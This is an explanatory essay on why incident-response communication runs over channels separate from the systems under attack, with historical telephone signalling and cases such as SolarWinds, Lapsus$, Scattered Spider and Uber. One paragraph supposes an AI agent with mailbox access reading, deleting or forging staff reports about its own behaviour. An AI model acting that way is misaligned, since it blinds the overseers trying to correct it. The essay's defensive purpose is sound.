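# Out-of-band incident response and why human escalation channels are kept separate from the systems they oversee

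## What out-of-band means and how an in-band channel fails

Out-of-band incident response means handling an attack on a computer system, or a failure of it, over communication paths that do not depend on that system. An incident is an event that harms or threatens a system, its data or other people, and the cause may be an attacker, a fault or an AI agent. Incident response is the organised work of detecting the problem, containing it, investigating it, repairing the damage and reporting what happened. The people doing this work need to talk to each other, and eventually they need a decision from someone with the authority to take steps such as switching off the company's servers. An escalation channel is the route by which a problem or a decision reaches that person.

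Suppose a company of two hundred people does nearly everything by email, and its policy is that staff report anything suspicious to a security mailbox. One morning an accountant types a password into a fake login page, and by noon an intruder controls the mail server. The accountant grows suspicious and sends a report to the security mailbox, which the intruder can open. The IT manager uses the same server to reply with questions and to ask the chief executive for permission to shut it down. Nobody has made a mistake since the accountant entered the password, but the company's only way to report the attack is through the system under attack.

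The security mailbox is an in-band channel because people's messages about the system they are using, watching or repairing travel over that same system. An out-of-band channel does not depend on that system, and an intruder inside the system cannot reach it. *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), an entry in the catalogue of attacks and defences that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, gives secure messaging apps, encrypted phone lines and satellite links as examples. The accountant's company could start with a printed list of mobile numbers.

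### Control tones on the talking line

The terms "in-band" and "out-of-band" come from telephone engineering, where the "band" was the range of frequencies that carried the voice. With minor exceptions, American exchanges, the offices that connect calls, long sent each other control signals on the same circuit that customers talked on (Ritchie and Menard, 1978, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*). On long-distance lines, most of those signals were audible tones. A single 2,600-hertz tone marked a line as idle, and pairs of tones from a set of six represented the digits of a number.

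A telephone mouthpiece picks up tones as readily as speech, so callers could send them too. A caller dialled a toll-free number and, before anyone answered, played a 2,600 hertz tone down the line. The distant exchange responded as if the caller had hung up, and cleared its end. The local exchange kept the call open because the caller's phone was still off the hook. When the tone stopped, the distant exchange waited for a new number, which the caller played in tone pairs. The new call went through, but the billing records showed a call to a toll-free number. Enthusiasts built a device for this called the "blue box".

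The Bell System, the AT&T group that ran the network, had itself published the frequencies the boxes used. The Computer History Museum's *Telephone "Blue Box"* cites articles from 1954 and 1960 in Bell's technical journal that listed them, and dates the spread of the boxes to 1971, when *Esquire* magazine cited those articles. History of Information, a reference site, repeats a common verdict that the 1960 article "gave away the keys to the kingdom". C. A. Dahlbom, one of that article's two authors, later co-wrote the official history of the system that replaced the tones.

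That replacement went into service in May 1976, between long-distance exchanges in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. The exchanges' processors now sent control messages over their own data link. In *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling: History and Description of a New Signaling System*, Dahlbom and Ryan (1978) stress the "complete independence" of that link from the customer's channel. On such a route, no equipment on the line would act on any tone a caller played.

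Fraud gets only half a sentence in Ritchie and Menard's list of reasons. The tones were slow. A call through several exchanges could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, and most of that time was signalling. The tones could express only a few kinds of message, and every voice channel needed expensive equipment at both ends. They could also fail by accident, without an attacker. A fault in the transmission equipment could cut off many tones at once, and because silence was itself a control signal, this could seriously disrupt the exchanges.

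The separate path was not new in 1976. Bell began a trial of one between New York and Philadelphia in 1922 and kept it running through the 1940s, but few other routes carried enough traffic to justify the expense. Separation also removed a check on the voice line. When the dialled number travels down the voice line, its arrival proves that the line works. A separate link doesn't provide that proof, so the engineers who designed the international version had to add a check of the speech path. Similarly, a working group call on mobile phones doesn't show whether the mail server is up.

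### Four ways the mailbox can fail

If an intruder can read the channel, the responders lose confidentiality. The intruder can learn which stolen accounts the team has found and when it plans to close them, and can get into others first. In April 2025, hackers inside the network of the Co-op, a British retailer, sent an extortion message to its head of cyber security in an internal Microsoft Teams chat, according to BBC News' *Co-op cyber attack affects customer data, firm admits, after hackers contact BBC*. The hackers had access to internal chats and calls, and the firm told staff to keep their cameras on in meetings, verify everyone attending and post nothing sensitive in Teams, according to BBC News' *Co-op cyber attack*.

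Blocking is quieter because nobody sees an outage, even though a message that never arrives is a loss of availability. MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2021) records that FIN4, a hacking group, set up rules in victims' Outlook accounts to delete any email containing words such as "hacked", "phish" or "malware". MITRE judges that the group probably wanted to stop the victims from communicating about its activities. Some mail servers let an administrator set such a rule for the whole organisation, so an intruder with those rights could remove every internal security notice before anyone opened it.

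The intruder can also forge messages, and the channel then loses authenticity, the assurance that a message comes from the person or body it names. In November 2021, hackers exploited a misconfigured FBI portal to send emails from what appeared to be a legitimate FBI address (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2021). DW's *Hackers break into FBI email server* (2021) reported that they sent thousands of emails falsely warning of a cyberattack. An intruder who alters genuine messages damages the channel's integrity. An organisation-wide mail rule can rewrite messages as well as delete them.

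An in-band channel can also go down with the system, a loss of availability that is easy to see. Defenders can cause this themselves. The Co-op shut off all remote access as a protective measure, so staff at home could not log in to any internal application that needed the company's private network. Those who needed their work tools had to travel to a Co-op site.

Of the four failures, only the outage is obvious to the people who rely on the channel. They may go on trusting a mailbox that an intruder is reading, filtering or writing in, and they may assume nothing is wrong when warnings stop arriving. Better security on the channel solves part of the problem. Encryption hides the contents of a message and a digital signature exposes a forgery, provided the intruder does not hold the keys. But neither can deliver an email that a rule has deleted or restore a dead server, so in those cases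 the message must go through another channel.

### Three practices under one name

Engineers use "out-of-band" for three different practices, and advice about one can mislead a reader who needs another.

In network management, "out-of-band" means reaching equipment over a separate network. An administrator who changes a distant router's settings through that same router may cut off the only path to it, and then someone has to drive there. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) adds a security reason: if management traffic has its own path, an intruder who takes over an employee's computer cannot use that computer to reach the network's controls.

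For people handling an incident, "out-of-band" means talking over a channel separate from the one in doubt. MITRE's 2024 entry advises organisations to plan such a channel in advance, to use instead of their own chat and email.

In login systems, "out-of-band" means confirming an action on a separate device, as when a website asks for a code it has just sent to the user's phone. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the user ten minutes to complete the step and forbids sending the code by email.

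A serious incident can call for all three. At the accountant's company, the staff agree by phone to isolate the mail server, and an administrator reaches the server over the management network. Before disconnecting it from the internet, the administrator confirms on a separate device that the order came from the chief executive.

### Listing what the two channels share

CSF Tools' *SC-37*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, argues that because out-of-band channels do not share the vulnerabilities of in-band ones, a compromise of the in-band channel will not harm them. This holds well for the post, one of its examples, since an intruder who copies an encrypted file from a network gains little if the key is sent by mail. Most channels called out-of-band are less separate from the network than the post is, so it is necessary to check whether a compromise of the in-band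 channel would affect them too.

The NSA describes a range of designs for management networks. In the most separate, an organisation builds the network out of its own cables and switches, and its administrators' computers connect to nothing else. In the least separate, management traffic runs through the same cables as everything else and software keeps the two apart, which costs less but protects less. The NSA warns that both networks in the cheaper design may use the same login server, a flaw people often overlook. An intruder who captures that server can cross from one network to the other, for instance by replaying a stolen, scrambled form of a password without learning the password itself.

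The login server in this case is a shared dependency, a component whose failure disables both a system and the channel meant to oversee it. Capture can be worse than failure because a captured channel still appears to work. One can judge a channel by listing everything it shares with the system. Suppose the accountant's company buys a second chat service for emergencies. If staff sign in with their usual company accounts, an intruder who has taken over those accounts can sign in too, and nobody can sign in if the login service is down. If staff open the chat on company laptops, whoever controls the laptops can see the screen. Both services may also run over the office network, or come from the same supplier, in which case a serious problem at the supplier can disable both. If only the IT manager can add people to the emergency chat, the channel depends on one person, who may be unreachable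 or whom the intruder may already be impersonating.

The incident determines which of these matters. Personal phones work well when an intruder is in the mail server, but not when the mobile network fails. NIST counts two channels as separate even if both end on the same device, as long as the device does not leak information from one to the other without the user taking part. This rule is sensible when an attacker has stolen a password but helps little when the attacker controls the phone. For industrial plants, MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2019) recommends using diverse technologies so that a single fault is less likely to stop all communication. It suggests, for example, radioing a technician in the field to operate the equipment by hand.

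AI agents belong on the list of things to check. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, a command line or email. Its operator, the organisation or person that runs it and answers for it, may give it the mail server password on its first day so that it can sort the mail, whereas an intruder would have to break in. If the agent starts deleting the wrong messages and staff report this to the security mailbox, it can read the report, delete it or reply in a colleague's name. If staff shut down the mail server to stop the agent, they lose the mailbox too. None of this requires bad intent. An agent told to clear out automated notices could delete the alert about its own behaviour along with the rest.

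## How a separate response channel is set up

A printed list of mobile numbers lets a company's staff talk to each other while an intruder controls the mail server. The company still has to decide who may join the call, who may switch off the servers, and when staff can trust email again. American agencies and MITRE have published guidance on some of this, but no single document covers all of it.

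### What the official guidance asks for

In NIST's current general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to write down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, to prepare a procedure for rebuilding the main login service, and to protect the records of the response. They do not mention out-of-band communication, possibly because, as they explain, practical details now change too fast for a fixed publication. The 2012 edition was more practical. According to Tandem, a software vendor, it suggested informing people through phone calls, paper notices and new voicemail greetings.

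MITRE describes the channel and lists the attacks it helps against, such as an intruder collecting email, reading chat or stopping services. It also recommends sending some automatic warnings out-of-band, for example when a mailbox suddenly starts forwarding messages in bulk. It gives no advice on accounts for the channel, drills or checking who has joined.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives the most practical instructions in its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for federal civilian agencies. CISA tells the agencies to arrange a method of out-of-band coordination in advance, along with a "war room" and a phone bridge or chat room, and to phone the users of compromised computers instead of emailing them. The playbooks do not specify when to switch channels, how to check who has joined or when to switch back.

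The NSA's 2020 paper covers how to reach equipment but not how people talk to each other. CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), written with the FBI and agencies from four other countries, is mainly about how service providers should inform customers during an outage, but it includes a recommendation that providers set up and regularly test backup methods such as phone trees, radios and conference bridges.

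### Accounts, devices and suppliers

The emergency channel needs its own accounts. Hudak (2022), in *To OOB, or Not to OOB*, writes that for companies using Microsoft's email and its login system, Active Directory, Microsoft Teams is not out-of-band, and neither is any other product that staff enter through Active Directory. Fried and Toledo (2026), in *5 critical gaps in incident response planning*, apply the same rule to the second step of a login, such as a code or a hardware key. They work for Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which sells help with such planning, but the advice follows from the threat, because an intruder who controls the company's login service can approve that second step as well.

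Password recovery can undo this separation. If the emergency chat sends its reset links to company email addresses, anyone who can read that email can take over the emergency accounts. Storing the emergency passwords in a password manager that staff open with their company login creates the same risk.

Responders also need devices that the intruder doesn't control. CISA recommends hardened workstations, which are computers with unnecessary functions removed and tight limits on use. Hudak suggests tablets set up in advance to connect, so that nobody has to remember how under pressure. The software that manages the company's laptops shouldn't manage these tablets, because an intruder who controls it can usually wipe or reconfigure every device it manages.

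Personal phones are cheaper, and staff already carry them. Hudak found that many clients planned to use text messages or WhatsApp on these phones until they learned that a court might make staff hand them over. *The Need for Out of Band Collaboration* (2022), a slide deck on the website of Iceland's central bank, adds that private messaging apps lack the user management and record-keeping organisations need. A personal phone is still much better than a compromised mailbox for the first call, but these problems matter more once the response has lasted a week and people are using their phones to send evidence.

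The company should choose a supplier it doesn't use for daily work and sign up before it needs the service. During a ransomware attack in 2019, the city of Baltimore told employees to open free Gmail accounts. Hudak reports that this broke Google's rules for such accounts and that so many sign-ups from one place looked suspicious. Google locked or deleted all the accounts. In some organisations, the people who plan for storms and floods have already bought a suitable service to reach staff, but the security team doesn't know about it.

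An outside IT firm can be a shared dependency too. Nelson and colleagues warn that service providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems and may be compromised themselves. If one firm runs both the company's network and its emergency chat, an intruder in that firm may reach both. CISA's CI Fortify programme asks water and power companies to plan for a crisis in which they cannot trust telecoms, the internet or their vendors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Mobile phones would not be a reliable separate channel in such a crisis.

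### The plan on paper

A response plan on the shared drive is useless to people who can't log in. Semperis, a security company that sells a response platform, advises keeping plans in an out-of-band system, and Hudak would upload them to the emergency file store before any incident. A printed second copy is sensible and should include the contact list, the procedure for rebuilding the login service, and the numbers of outside investigators, lawyers and the insurer. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry site, recommends verifying the contacts in advance. Otherwise the team may discover during an incident that a phone number is out of date.

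### When to switch and whom to admit

Hudak says a team should switch to the separate channel automatically once an incident reaches a high severity level or there are signs that someone has compromised normal communications. Proving that an intruder is not reading the company's email can take days, and a team that waits for proof either way risks discussing its plans where an intruder can read them. A false alarm inconveniences the team for an hour or two.

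The team shouldn't announce the move in the channel it is leaving. A chat message telling everyone to change apps warns the intruder and may give away where the team is going. Keeping some routine chatter going in the old channel may also help, since sudden silence could alert the intruder. CISA advises agencies more generally to avoid "tipping off" an attacker, including by phoning users and by not sending malware samples to public analysis services, where the attacker may notice them.

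None of the five documents explains how to check who has joined, although intruders have joined real response calls. In a workable method, one person calls each participant on the number in the printed list, admits them one at a time and removes any name that nobody can account for. CMS's *The Cyber Continuum* (2026) warns that criminals can imitate executives' voices with AI, so recognising a voice is no longer enough. A code word agreed in person is harder to fake. Hudak would limit the channel to people needed for the response, which also leaves fewer people to check.

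### Authority and records

A team with a private channel can still lose hours finding someone with the authority to act. John Strand, who owns a security firm, raises this problem in his criticism of CISA's 2026 guide, reported in *Avoid “PR Spin” in IT/OT Outages, CISA Advises* (Alger, 2026). In Strand's experience, the decision to cut network access is passed from one manager to the next while the attack continues. Strand wants plans to name the person who decides and to protect that person from blame if the shutdown proves unnecessary.

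Fried and Toledo give the same advice more formally. They recommend that leaders approve a table in advance showing who carries out each containment step, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. The table needs a deputy for each person named. A time limit makes this authority easier to grant, because a board that would never let an IT manager shut down the company's systems indefinitely may agree to 24 hours. Nelson and colleagues similarly advise teams to consider how long a containment measure will last, from an emergency fix for a few hours to a permanent change.

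Someone also has to record what the team does. Nelson and colleagues accept a paper logbook, recordings or automatic logging, provided the team protects the record and only authorised people can see it. CISA asks for storage that only responders can access. Lawyers may require the company to keep every message, so an app that deletes messages after a day can cause problems later.

The systems' own logs need similar protection. A tamper-resistant log is kept where anyone whose actions it records cannot alter or delete it. Copying logs to a separate server achieves this only if the intruder can't also administer that server and the copies arrive. Fried and Toledo describe investigators who needed remote login records and found that the feed supplying them had broken months earlier.

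### Physical and virtual management networks

After someone orders a shutdown, an administrator has to reach the machines over a management network. The NSA describes two designs for this network, one with its own cables and one that shares the office network's cables, and they protect against different things.

In the physical design, every router, switch and server has an extra port that connects only to the management network. An infected office laptop can't reach this network, which also keeps working if the office network is overloaded or misconfigured. For the most important devices, the NSA suggests that administrators connect through a console switch, which carries typed commands to a device but gives that device no network path to its neighbours. This prevents a compromised firewall from attacking the rest of the management network. The physical design is expensive because it requires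 buying and maintaining a second set of equipment.

The virtual design also stops an ordinary infected laptop from reaching the controls, as long as the software settings are right. The NSA's main worry is that a device on the office network may capture management traffic, or that a mistake may misroute it. Strong encryption keeps captured traffic unreadable, but a cut cable or failed switch still takes down both networks at once.

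A mid-sized company can reasonably use physical separation for the login servers and firewalls and virtual separation for the rest. Whether the separation is physical or virtual, the NSA recommends having at least two computers for managing the network, so that administrators aren't locked out if one breaks. It warns about shared logging services as well as shared login servers.

### A stolen login service, hour by hour

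Suppose a furniture maker has 500 employees and runs its own servers. Its login service checks each person's password and confirms their identity to email, chat and the shared drive. Early on Tuesday, an intruder gains administrator rights over the login service and can sign in as anyone, reset any password or lock anyone out. What happens that morning depends heavily on the company's response plan.

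At 8 a.m. a help-desk worker notices an administrator account that nobody recognises. Under the in-band plan, the worker emails the security mailbox. The login service controls access to that mailbox, so the intruder, who is signed in as the security manager, opens it and deletes the message. Under the separate plan, the worker calls a duty number printed on the back of the staff badge. That call depends on the mobile network, which the intruder doesn't control.

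Even under the in-band plan, the security manager has heard about the account by 9 a.m., from a conversation in the corridor, and starts a video call in the company chat. An account in the name of an engineer who is on holiday joins with its camera off. The chat, too, admits anyone the login service authenticates. Under the separate plan, the manager takes a tablet from a locked cupboard, opens the emergency chat and phones six people from the printed list before admitting them. The lawyer's tablet has a flat battery, so the lawyer joins by phone.

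At 10 a.m. the team wants to take the login, mail and chat servers off the network. The in-band plan requires approval from the chief executive, who is travelling. The manager asks by email, and the intruder replies from the chief executive's account, telling the team to wait until the end of the day. The team was relying on an email account as proof of identity. The separate plan allows the security manager or a named deputy to disconnect those servers for up to 24 hours, so the manager gives the order and phones the chief executive afterwards.

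At 11 a.m. the in-band team loses patience and decides to go ahead, but the intruder has locked the administrators' accounts, which depend on the service the team wants to stop. Someone eventually pulls out the cables in the server room. This works, but it also ends the team's video call and cuts off the shared drive where the response plan is stored. Under the separate plan, an administrator uses a computer attached only to the management network and signs in with a password that the management network's own login server checks. The administrator then isolates the three servers one by one. Staff lose email and chat under this plan too, but the responders can still talk to each other.

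At noon, somebody has to tell 500 people what is happening. The in-band team can't get employees' phone numbers because they are in a personnel system behind the company login, so managers walk around the building and people at home hear nothing. The separate plan includes a service that texts employees using its own copy of the numbers. The copy is a month old and lacks eleven new employees, so their managers call them.

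Under the separate plan, outside investigators arrive at 2 p.m. because their number was on the printed list. They work on the management network through emergency accounts that the company approved in advance, as Fried and Toledo also recommend. The in-band team spends an hour finding a copy of the investigators' contract. When the investigators arrive, nobody can create accounts for them because new accounts depend on the login service.

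A team that has its recovery instructions on paper and a backup with its own password can start rebuilding while the shared drive and login service are down. If the instructions are only on the shared drive, the team can't read them during the outage, and if the backup software relies on the login service to verify the administrator, the team may be locked out of its backups.

The in-band team gets email running again on Wednesday night and returns to it at once. The intruder had left a rule that forwards the security manager's mail to an outside address, and the rule still runs on the restored server. Under the separate plan, the team stays on the emergency chat until Friday. By then the investigators have checked the rebuilt servers and the mail rules, and staff have collected new passwords in person. Hudak likewise advises treating the separate channel as temporary but using it until the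 company has verified the normal ones. The manager then saves the chat messages for the lawyers and closes the guests' accounts.

The separate plan has its own weak points. Several of its steps depend on the mobile network, and someone needs the key to the cupboard to get the tablets. If the mobile network had failed on the same morning, the help-desk worker would have had to find the security manager on foot.

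### Drills and survey figures

In a 2026 survey by Sygnia, an incident response firm, 96% of organisations had a documented plan and 99% had tested plans in a discussion exercise or simulation, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *How connected ecosystems test incident response plans*. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* reports that the survey covered 600 senior security decision-makers and that 73% would not be fully ready to carry out their plan if a major attack came the next day.

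BetaNews' *Enterprises struggle with serious gaps in cyber response plans* describes a survey of 1,000 businesses, commissioned by Semperis, in which 96% had a cyber response plan. When asked what got in the way of a good response, 48% named communication gaps between teams and 45% named out-of-date plans.

CMS, a law firm that advises companies on breaches, surveyed 400 executives at businesses with revenue of at least $1 billion. Only 40% said their business had simulated a breach in the past 12 months, although 64% were very confident in their preparation. The 40% figure is probably lower than Sygnia's 99% partly because CMS asked about a single year. CMS also surveyed lawyers and finance leaders, who may not hear about every exercise. All three sponsors sell help with incidents and have an interest in finding companies unprepared.

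None of these percentages measures how many organisations have a separate channel, or whether those channels work. The closest evidence is an anecdote from Denis Calderone, the technology chief of the security firm Suzu Labs, who told Alger that exercises for clients begin by taking away email, Teams and the public status page. Calderone said most organisations "completely fall apart at that point". An exercise that leaves those tools running can't reveal this problem, so a company that has never tested its separate channel may still truthfully report that it has tested its plan.

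CISA tells federal agencies to test their alerts and communications every quarter, and Hudak recommends testing them at least once a year. Énergir, a Canadian gas company that CMS interviewed, runs a 12-hour simulation every three years. Its security chief recommends taking away executives' laptops to make the exercise more urgent. A smaller company could start by calling every number on its printed list one Sunday evening and counting how many people join the emergency chat within half an hour.

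## Intruders in the response: SolarWinds and Scattered Spider

Intruders often leave email and chat running, which can let them follow the response. An exercise that begins by taking those tools away prepares a team only for losing them. The spies behind the 2020 SolarWinds intrusion got into the email of American officials whose job was to hunt foreign hackers. Members of two criminal groups, Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider, have joined companies' conference calls about how to remove them.

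### SolarWinds and the responders' email

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor and manage their networks. Intruders broke into the process SolarWinds uses to build Orion and inserted a malicious version of one file. The file carried SolarWinds's genuine digital signature, so customers installed it as part of an ordinary update. It then contacted an internet address the intruders controlled, using traffic that imitated Orion's own, and the intruders chose which customers to pursue further. Customers commonly gave Orion wide privileges over their networks, so each infected copy was a good starting point for further intrusion. *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails* (Suderman, 2021) reports at least nine federal agencies and dozens of companies among the victims. The intrusions had begun by March 2020, but a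 private security company didn't discover them until December. The US government blames Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denies any role.

The intruders reached people's email through the login service. When an employee signs in, the service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Email, file storage and other services admit anyone whose token has a valid signature. According to CISA's alert AA20-352A, *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the intruders used administrator rights to capture the signing certificate and then made their own valid tokens, so they no longer needed anyone's password. An emergency chat service that accepted the same tokens would have let them in too, which is why Hudak insists on separate accounts.

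In its own investigations, CISA saw intruders target the email accounts of key personnel, including IT and incident response staff. It therefore told agencies to treat any discussion of findings or repairs as very sensitive, and to draw up an "operational security plan" and circulate it over out-of-band channels. The plan should cover how staff and leaders are to use those channels, whom to call for decisions, and what to tell outsiders and the press. It should also specify which "normal business" is still allowed on the suspect network. A large agency can't give up email for the weeks an investigation takes, so its staff need to know which subjects to keep out of it.

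The Department of Homeland Security, of which CISA is a part, was among the victims. The intruders reached email accounts of its acting secretary, Chad Wolf, and of staff who hunted for foreign threats. In the days after the discovery, Wolf and other top officials communicated using new phones that had been wiped clean and the encrypted messaging app Signal. Current and former officials who would not be named told Suderman this. The department said only that the intruders had targeted a small number of accounts.

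Loss of confidentiality is the only one of the four ways a channel can fail that is on record here. Neither CISA nor Suderman reports that the intruders blocked or forged messages. What the intruders learned is not public, but they could have found out from a threat hunter's mailbox what the department was looking for and whether it had noticed them.

A separate channel could have hidden the plan to expel the intruders. Secrecy mattered because they had attached their own credentials to victims' cloud applications and could have added more with advance warning. But a separate channel would have made no difference in the nine months before December, when nobody had a reason to switch to it. It also would not have helped the Federal Aviation Administration with its main difficulty, which was the weeks-long task of working out how many of its servers ran SolarWinds software.

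SolarWinds also complicates the advice to build a separate management network. Orion is a management tool, so it may well sit on that network, and a malicious update from the supplier would then compromise the network that is supposed to be safe. CISA's instructions for rebuilding Orion therefore call for blocking all traffic between the management network and everything outside it, with an extra check that the computers running Orion can't reach the internet. This prevents a malicious file on the network from receiving instructions from the attackers. It is also inconvenient, because an administrator has to bring in each update by some other route.

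### Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider on the call

Lapsus$ was far less patient than the SolarWinds intruders. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes a loose group with eight to ten known members in April 2022, some of them teenagers, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. The board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, found that the group got into well-defended companies mostly by fooling people and buying stolen passwords. Scattered Spider, which BBC News calls a potential spin-off, uses many of the same methods against large companies and the outside firms that run their IT help desks.

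Microsoft reported in March 2022 that Lapsus$ used its victims' incident response as part of the attack. After copying a company's data, the group often deleted the company's systems, on site and in the cloud, which triggered the company's crisis procedure. Members then joined the crisis calls and the discussions on Slack and Teams. Microsoft judged that they learned about the victim's state of mind and knowledge of the intrusion, and gained a place to make extortion demands.

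Sometimes the group also took control of the company's email. Once it had enough privileges in a victim's cloud service, it created its own administrator accounts and set a rule that sent all mail entering or leaving the organisation to one of them. It then removed every other top-level administrator. The group could read the company's mail, and nobody at the company had the rights to delete the rule. Microsoft recommends keeping the details of emergency administrator accounts offline. This protects the password, but an intruder who is removing administrators can still remove the emergency account if it belongs to the same cloud service.

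The Cyber Safety Review Board heard of one case in which Lapsus$ joined a victim's incident response call, took control of a shared screen, and deleted resources while the victim watched. A team can prevent this by making shared screens view-only, though it is better to keep intruders off the call.

The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (AA23-320A, 2023), written with CISA and agencies from Canada, Australia and Britain and updated in July 2025, shows that the practice outlived Lapsus$. It reports that the group often searches a victim's Slack, Teams and email for conversations about the intrusion and any security response. Its members also frequently join response calls, probably to find out how the security team is hunting them and to prepare new ways in. Sometimes they create a new employee account for the purpose and back it with a fake social media profile, so a responder who looks up the unfamiliar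 name finds a plausible career.

These intruders broke confidentiality by reading and listening, and authenticity by posing as staff. Their deletions also caused outages. If the responders had used a separate channel with its own accounts, the intruders could not have searched their conversation with stolen company logins. The channel would not have restored a deleted server, and it would have kept an impostor off the call only if someone checked who was joining.

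The evidence that separate channels work in practice is favourable but limited. The board spoke to nearly 40 organisations and individuals and concluded that "highly effective organizations" used out-of-band communications to coordinate without the intruders watching. It cites one victim, one security company and Microsoft's account as evidence of the benefit. Organisations with a separate channel had probably prepared in other ways too, and some known victims declined to take part, so the review can't show how much the channel itself helped. The advisory on Scattered Spider lists many protective measures, most of them meant to keep intruders out or limit the damage. It doesn't list a separate channel, so a company could follow all of its advice and still hold response calls on Teams.

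Privacy also matters for the responders' safety. The board heard of attackers who published security professionals' personal details, and of others who made false emergency reports to send armed police to their homes. Keeping the list of participants off the company's systems means intruders can't find it there, but they can still target the many investigators who are known by name.

### Uber's text messages

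On 15 September 2022, Uber's employees learned by text message that something was wrong. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the password of a contractor whose personal device was infected with malware. Each time the attacker tried to log in, Uber's system asked the contractor to approve the attempt. This blocked the attacker at first, but after repeated requests the contractor accepted one. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts and gained extensive permissions in several tools, including Google's office software and Slack. Uber believed the attacker was affiliated with Lapsus$.

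The attacker posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel and altered Uber's internet settings so that some internal sites showed employees a graphic image. *Uber employees are being barraged with obscene images in a major hack* (Robison, 2022) describes what happened next, based on an employee's account and screenshots. At about 3 p.m. Pacific time, staff received automated texts saying that a phishing attack was under way, and later one telling them to "stop using Slack until further notice". Some engineers stayed on Slack and taunted the intruder, and one asked whether the hacker could take down Jira, which they use to track their work. Other employees, worried that the intruder had their financial details, were angry about the jokes.

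Confidentiality failed because the attacker downloaded some Slack messages and information from a finance tool. The attacker also got into the dashboard where outside researchers report security flaws in Uber's software. Uber said it had fixed the flaws in any reports the attacker could open. Unrepaired flaws could have given the attacker a way back in. Authenticity also failed, because the company-wide post came from someone else's account. Uber then caused a partial outage by disabling many internal tools, and staff still had no access to their systems hours after the first warning.

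The texts told employees worldwide to stop trusting Slack, and they did not depend on Slack for delivery. But they were announcements, with no sign that employees could reply with questions, and they could not make anyone obey. To clear a compromised channel, a company has to close it as well as ask people to leave. Neither Uber's account nor Robison's article describes how the responders talked to one another, so the case supports having a separate way to warn staff but doesn't show how well a separate response call would have worked.

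Marks & Spencer staff seem to have had fewer resources during the 2025 cyber attack. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Marks and Spencer lacked business continuity plan amid ongoing cyber attack chaos* reports that an unnamed insider told Sky News that staff were barred from their work devices and using personal ones instead, and that the company had no plan for an attack. This is one stressed person's account, and executives may have had a plan that the insider never saw.

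### Impostors and security questions

A separate channel is only as secure as the identity checks on the people who join it, and in 2025 Scattered Spider's methods were defeating staff whose job included checking identities. The Co-op's chief digital information officer, Rob Elsey, described one attack to British MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On Friday 25 April, someone impersonated a Co-op employee, answered several security questions correctly and got the employee's account reset. About an hour later, the intruder began to misuse the account. The company's systems raised an alert within minutes, and its staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts. At the same hearing, the chairman of Marks & Spencer also blamed "sophisticated impersonation", The Grocer reports.

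A correct answer to a security question is weak proof of identity if the answer exists in a record that an impostor can steal or buy. The FBI and its partners describe a series of phone calls in which Scattered Spider first learns what a help desk requires for a password reset. The group then calls employees and help desks to collect those details about one person, fills gaps from social media and leaked databases, and finally calls posing as that person. Lapsus$ had worked in a similar way. According to Microsoft, the group chose a caller who sounded like a native English speaker, and its callers could answer prompts such as "mother's maiden name".

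The emergency channel usually has its own help desk, even if that is just one colleague who holds the administrator password. An impostor might call that colleague, report a lost tablet and ask for a new login. The security of the responders' separate accounts would then depend on the colleague's judgment over the phone, so whoever can reset those accounts should do it only in person.

The Co-op kept holding its meetings on Teams, with cameras on. Kennedys' *Lessons from the recent retail cyber attacks* (2025) says the attackers were believed to hold the usernames and passwords of all employees. If so, a familiar name in the participant list didn't prove who had joined, and staff had to rely on the cameras. Jen Ellis, a security consultant, told BBC News that cameras let work continue while ensuring that people are who they claim to be. The company also told staff not to record or transcribe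 Teams calls, a sensible rule when an intruder may be able to open the files.

A separate channel would have spared the Co-op's responders some of these precautions, but it would not have stopped the password reset or the copying of members' personal details, or shortened the repair by much. On the Thursday after the break-in, software inside the network tried to contact the attackers' website, and the company cut off communication in that part of the network while it rebuilt about 40 key pieces of equipment. It restored service about 14 days later, which is longer than the several days that Microsoft advises responders to cover in an out-of-band plan. Elsey credited a rehearsal of the same scenario, in which the leaders had learned who would take which role.

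Transport for London used the strictest check. After an attack that the BBC attributes to Scattered Spider, it required all staff to report to its security teams in person, which an intruder on another continent can't do. Checking everyone this way before a conference call would be slow, but a company could check the handful of people who run the response and let them vouch for others.

### When a voice proves less

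In 2022, Microsoft advised companies to monitor response calls for unauthorised attendees and to verify participants "visually or audibly". This was reasonable advice against a teenager who joined from a stolen account and kept the camera off. But CMS warns of voice imitation, so the advice needs revising for teams that rely only on recognising participants.

Voice imitation does the most harm among people who know each other. A help desk worker who has never met the caller can't recognize their voice, so a confident stranger with the right answers can still succeed without imitating anyone. A security manager who has worked with an engineer for six years could once rely on recognizing the engineer's voice, but that check is now less reliable. An intruder who has listened silently to three response calls could have recorded everyone who spoke and could use those recordings to imitate them.

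Cameras are still worth switching on. They expose an unprepared intruder and force a prepared one to keep up a moving likeness of someone else while colleagues ask unexpected questions. But they help only if the others know what the person should look like. An intruder posing as an invented contractor can appear with a real face, because nobody has an earlier one to compare it with. The team therefore has to check both that each participant is the named person and that the named person belongs on the call. For most people, the team can check the second point against a list printed before the break-in. After an intrusion as long as SolarWinds, someone should also check the list with the managers of the people on it, in case the company printed it from a directory that the intruders had already edited.

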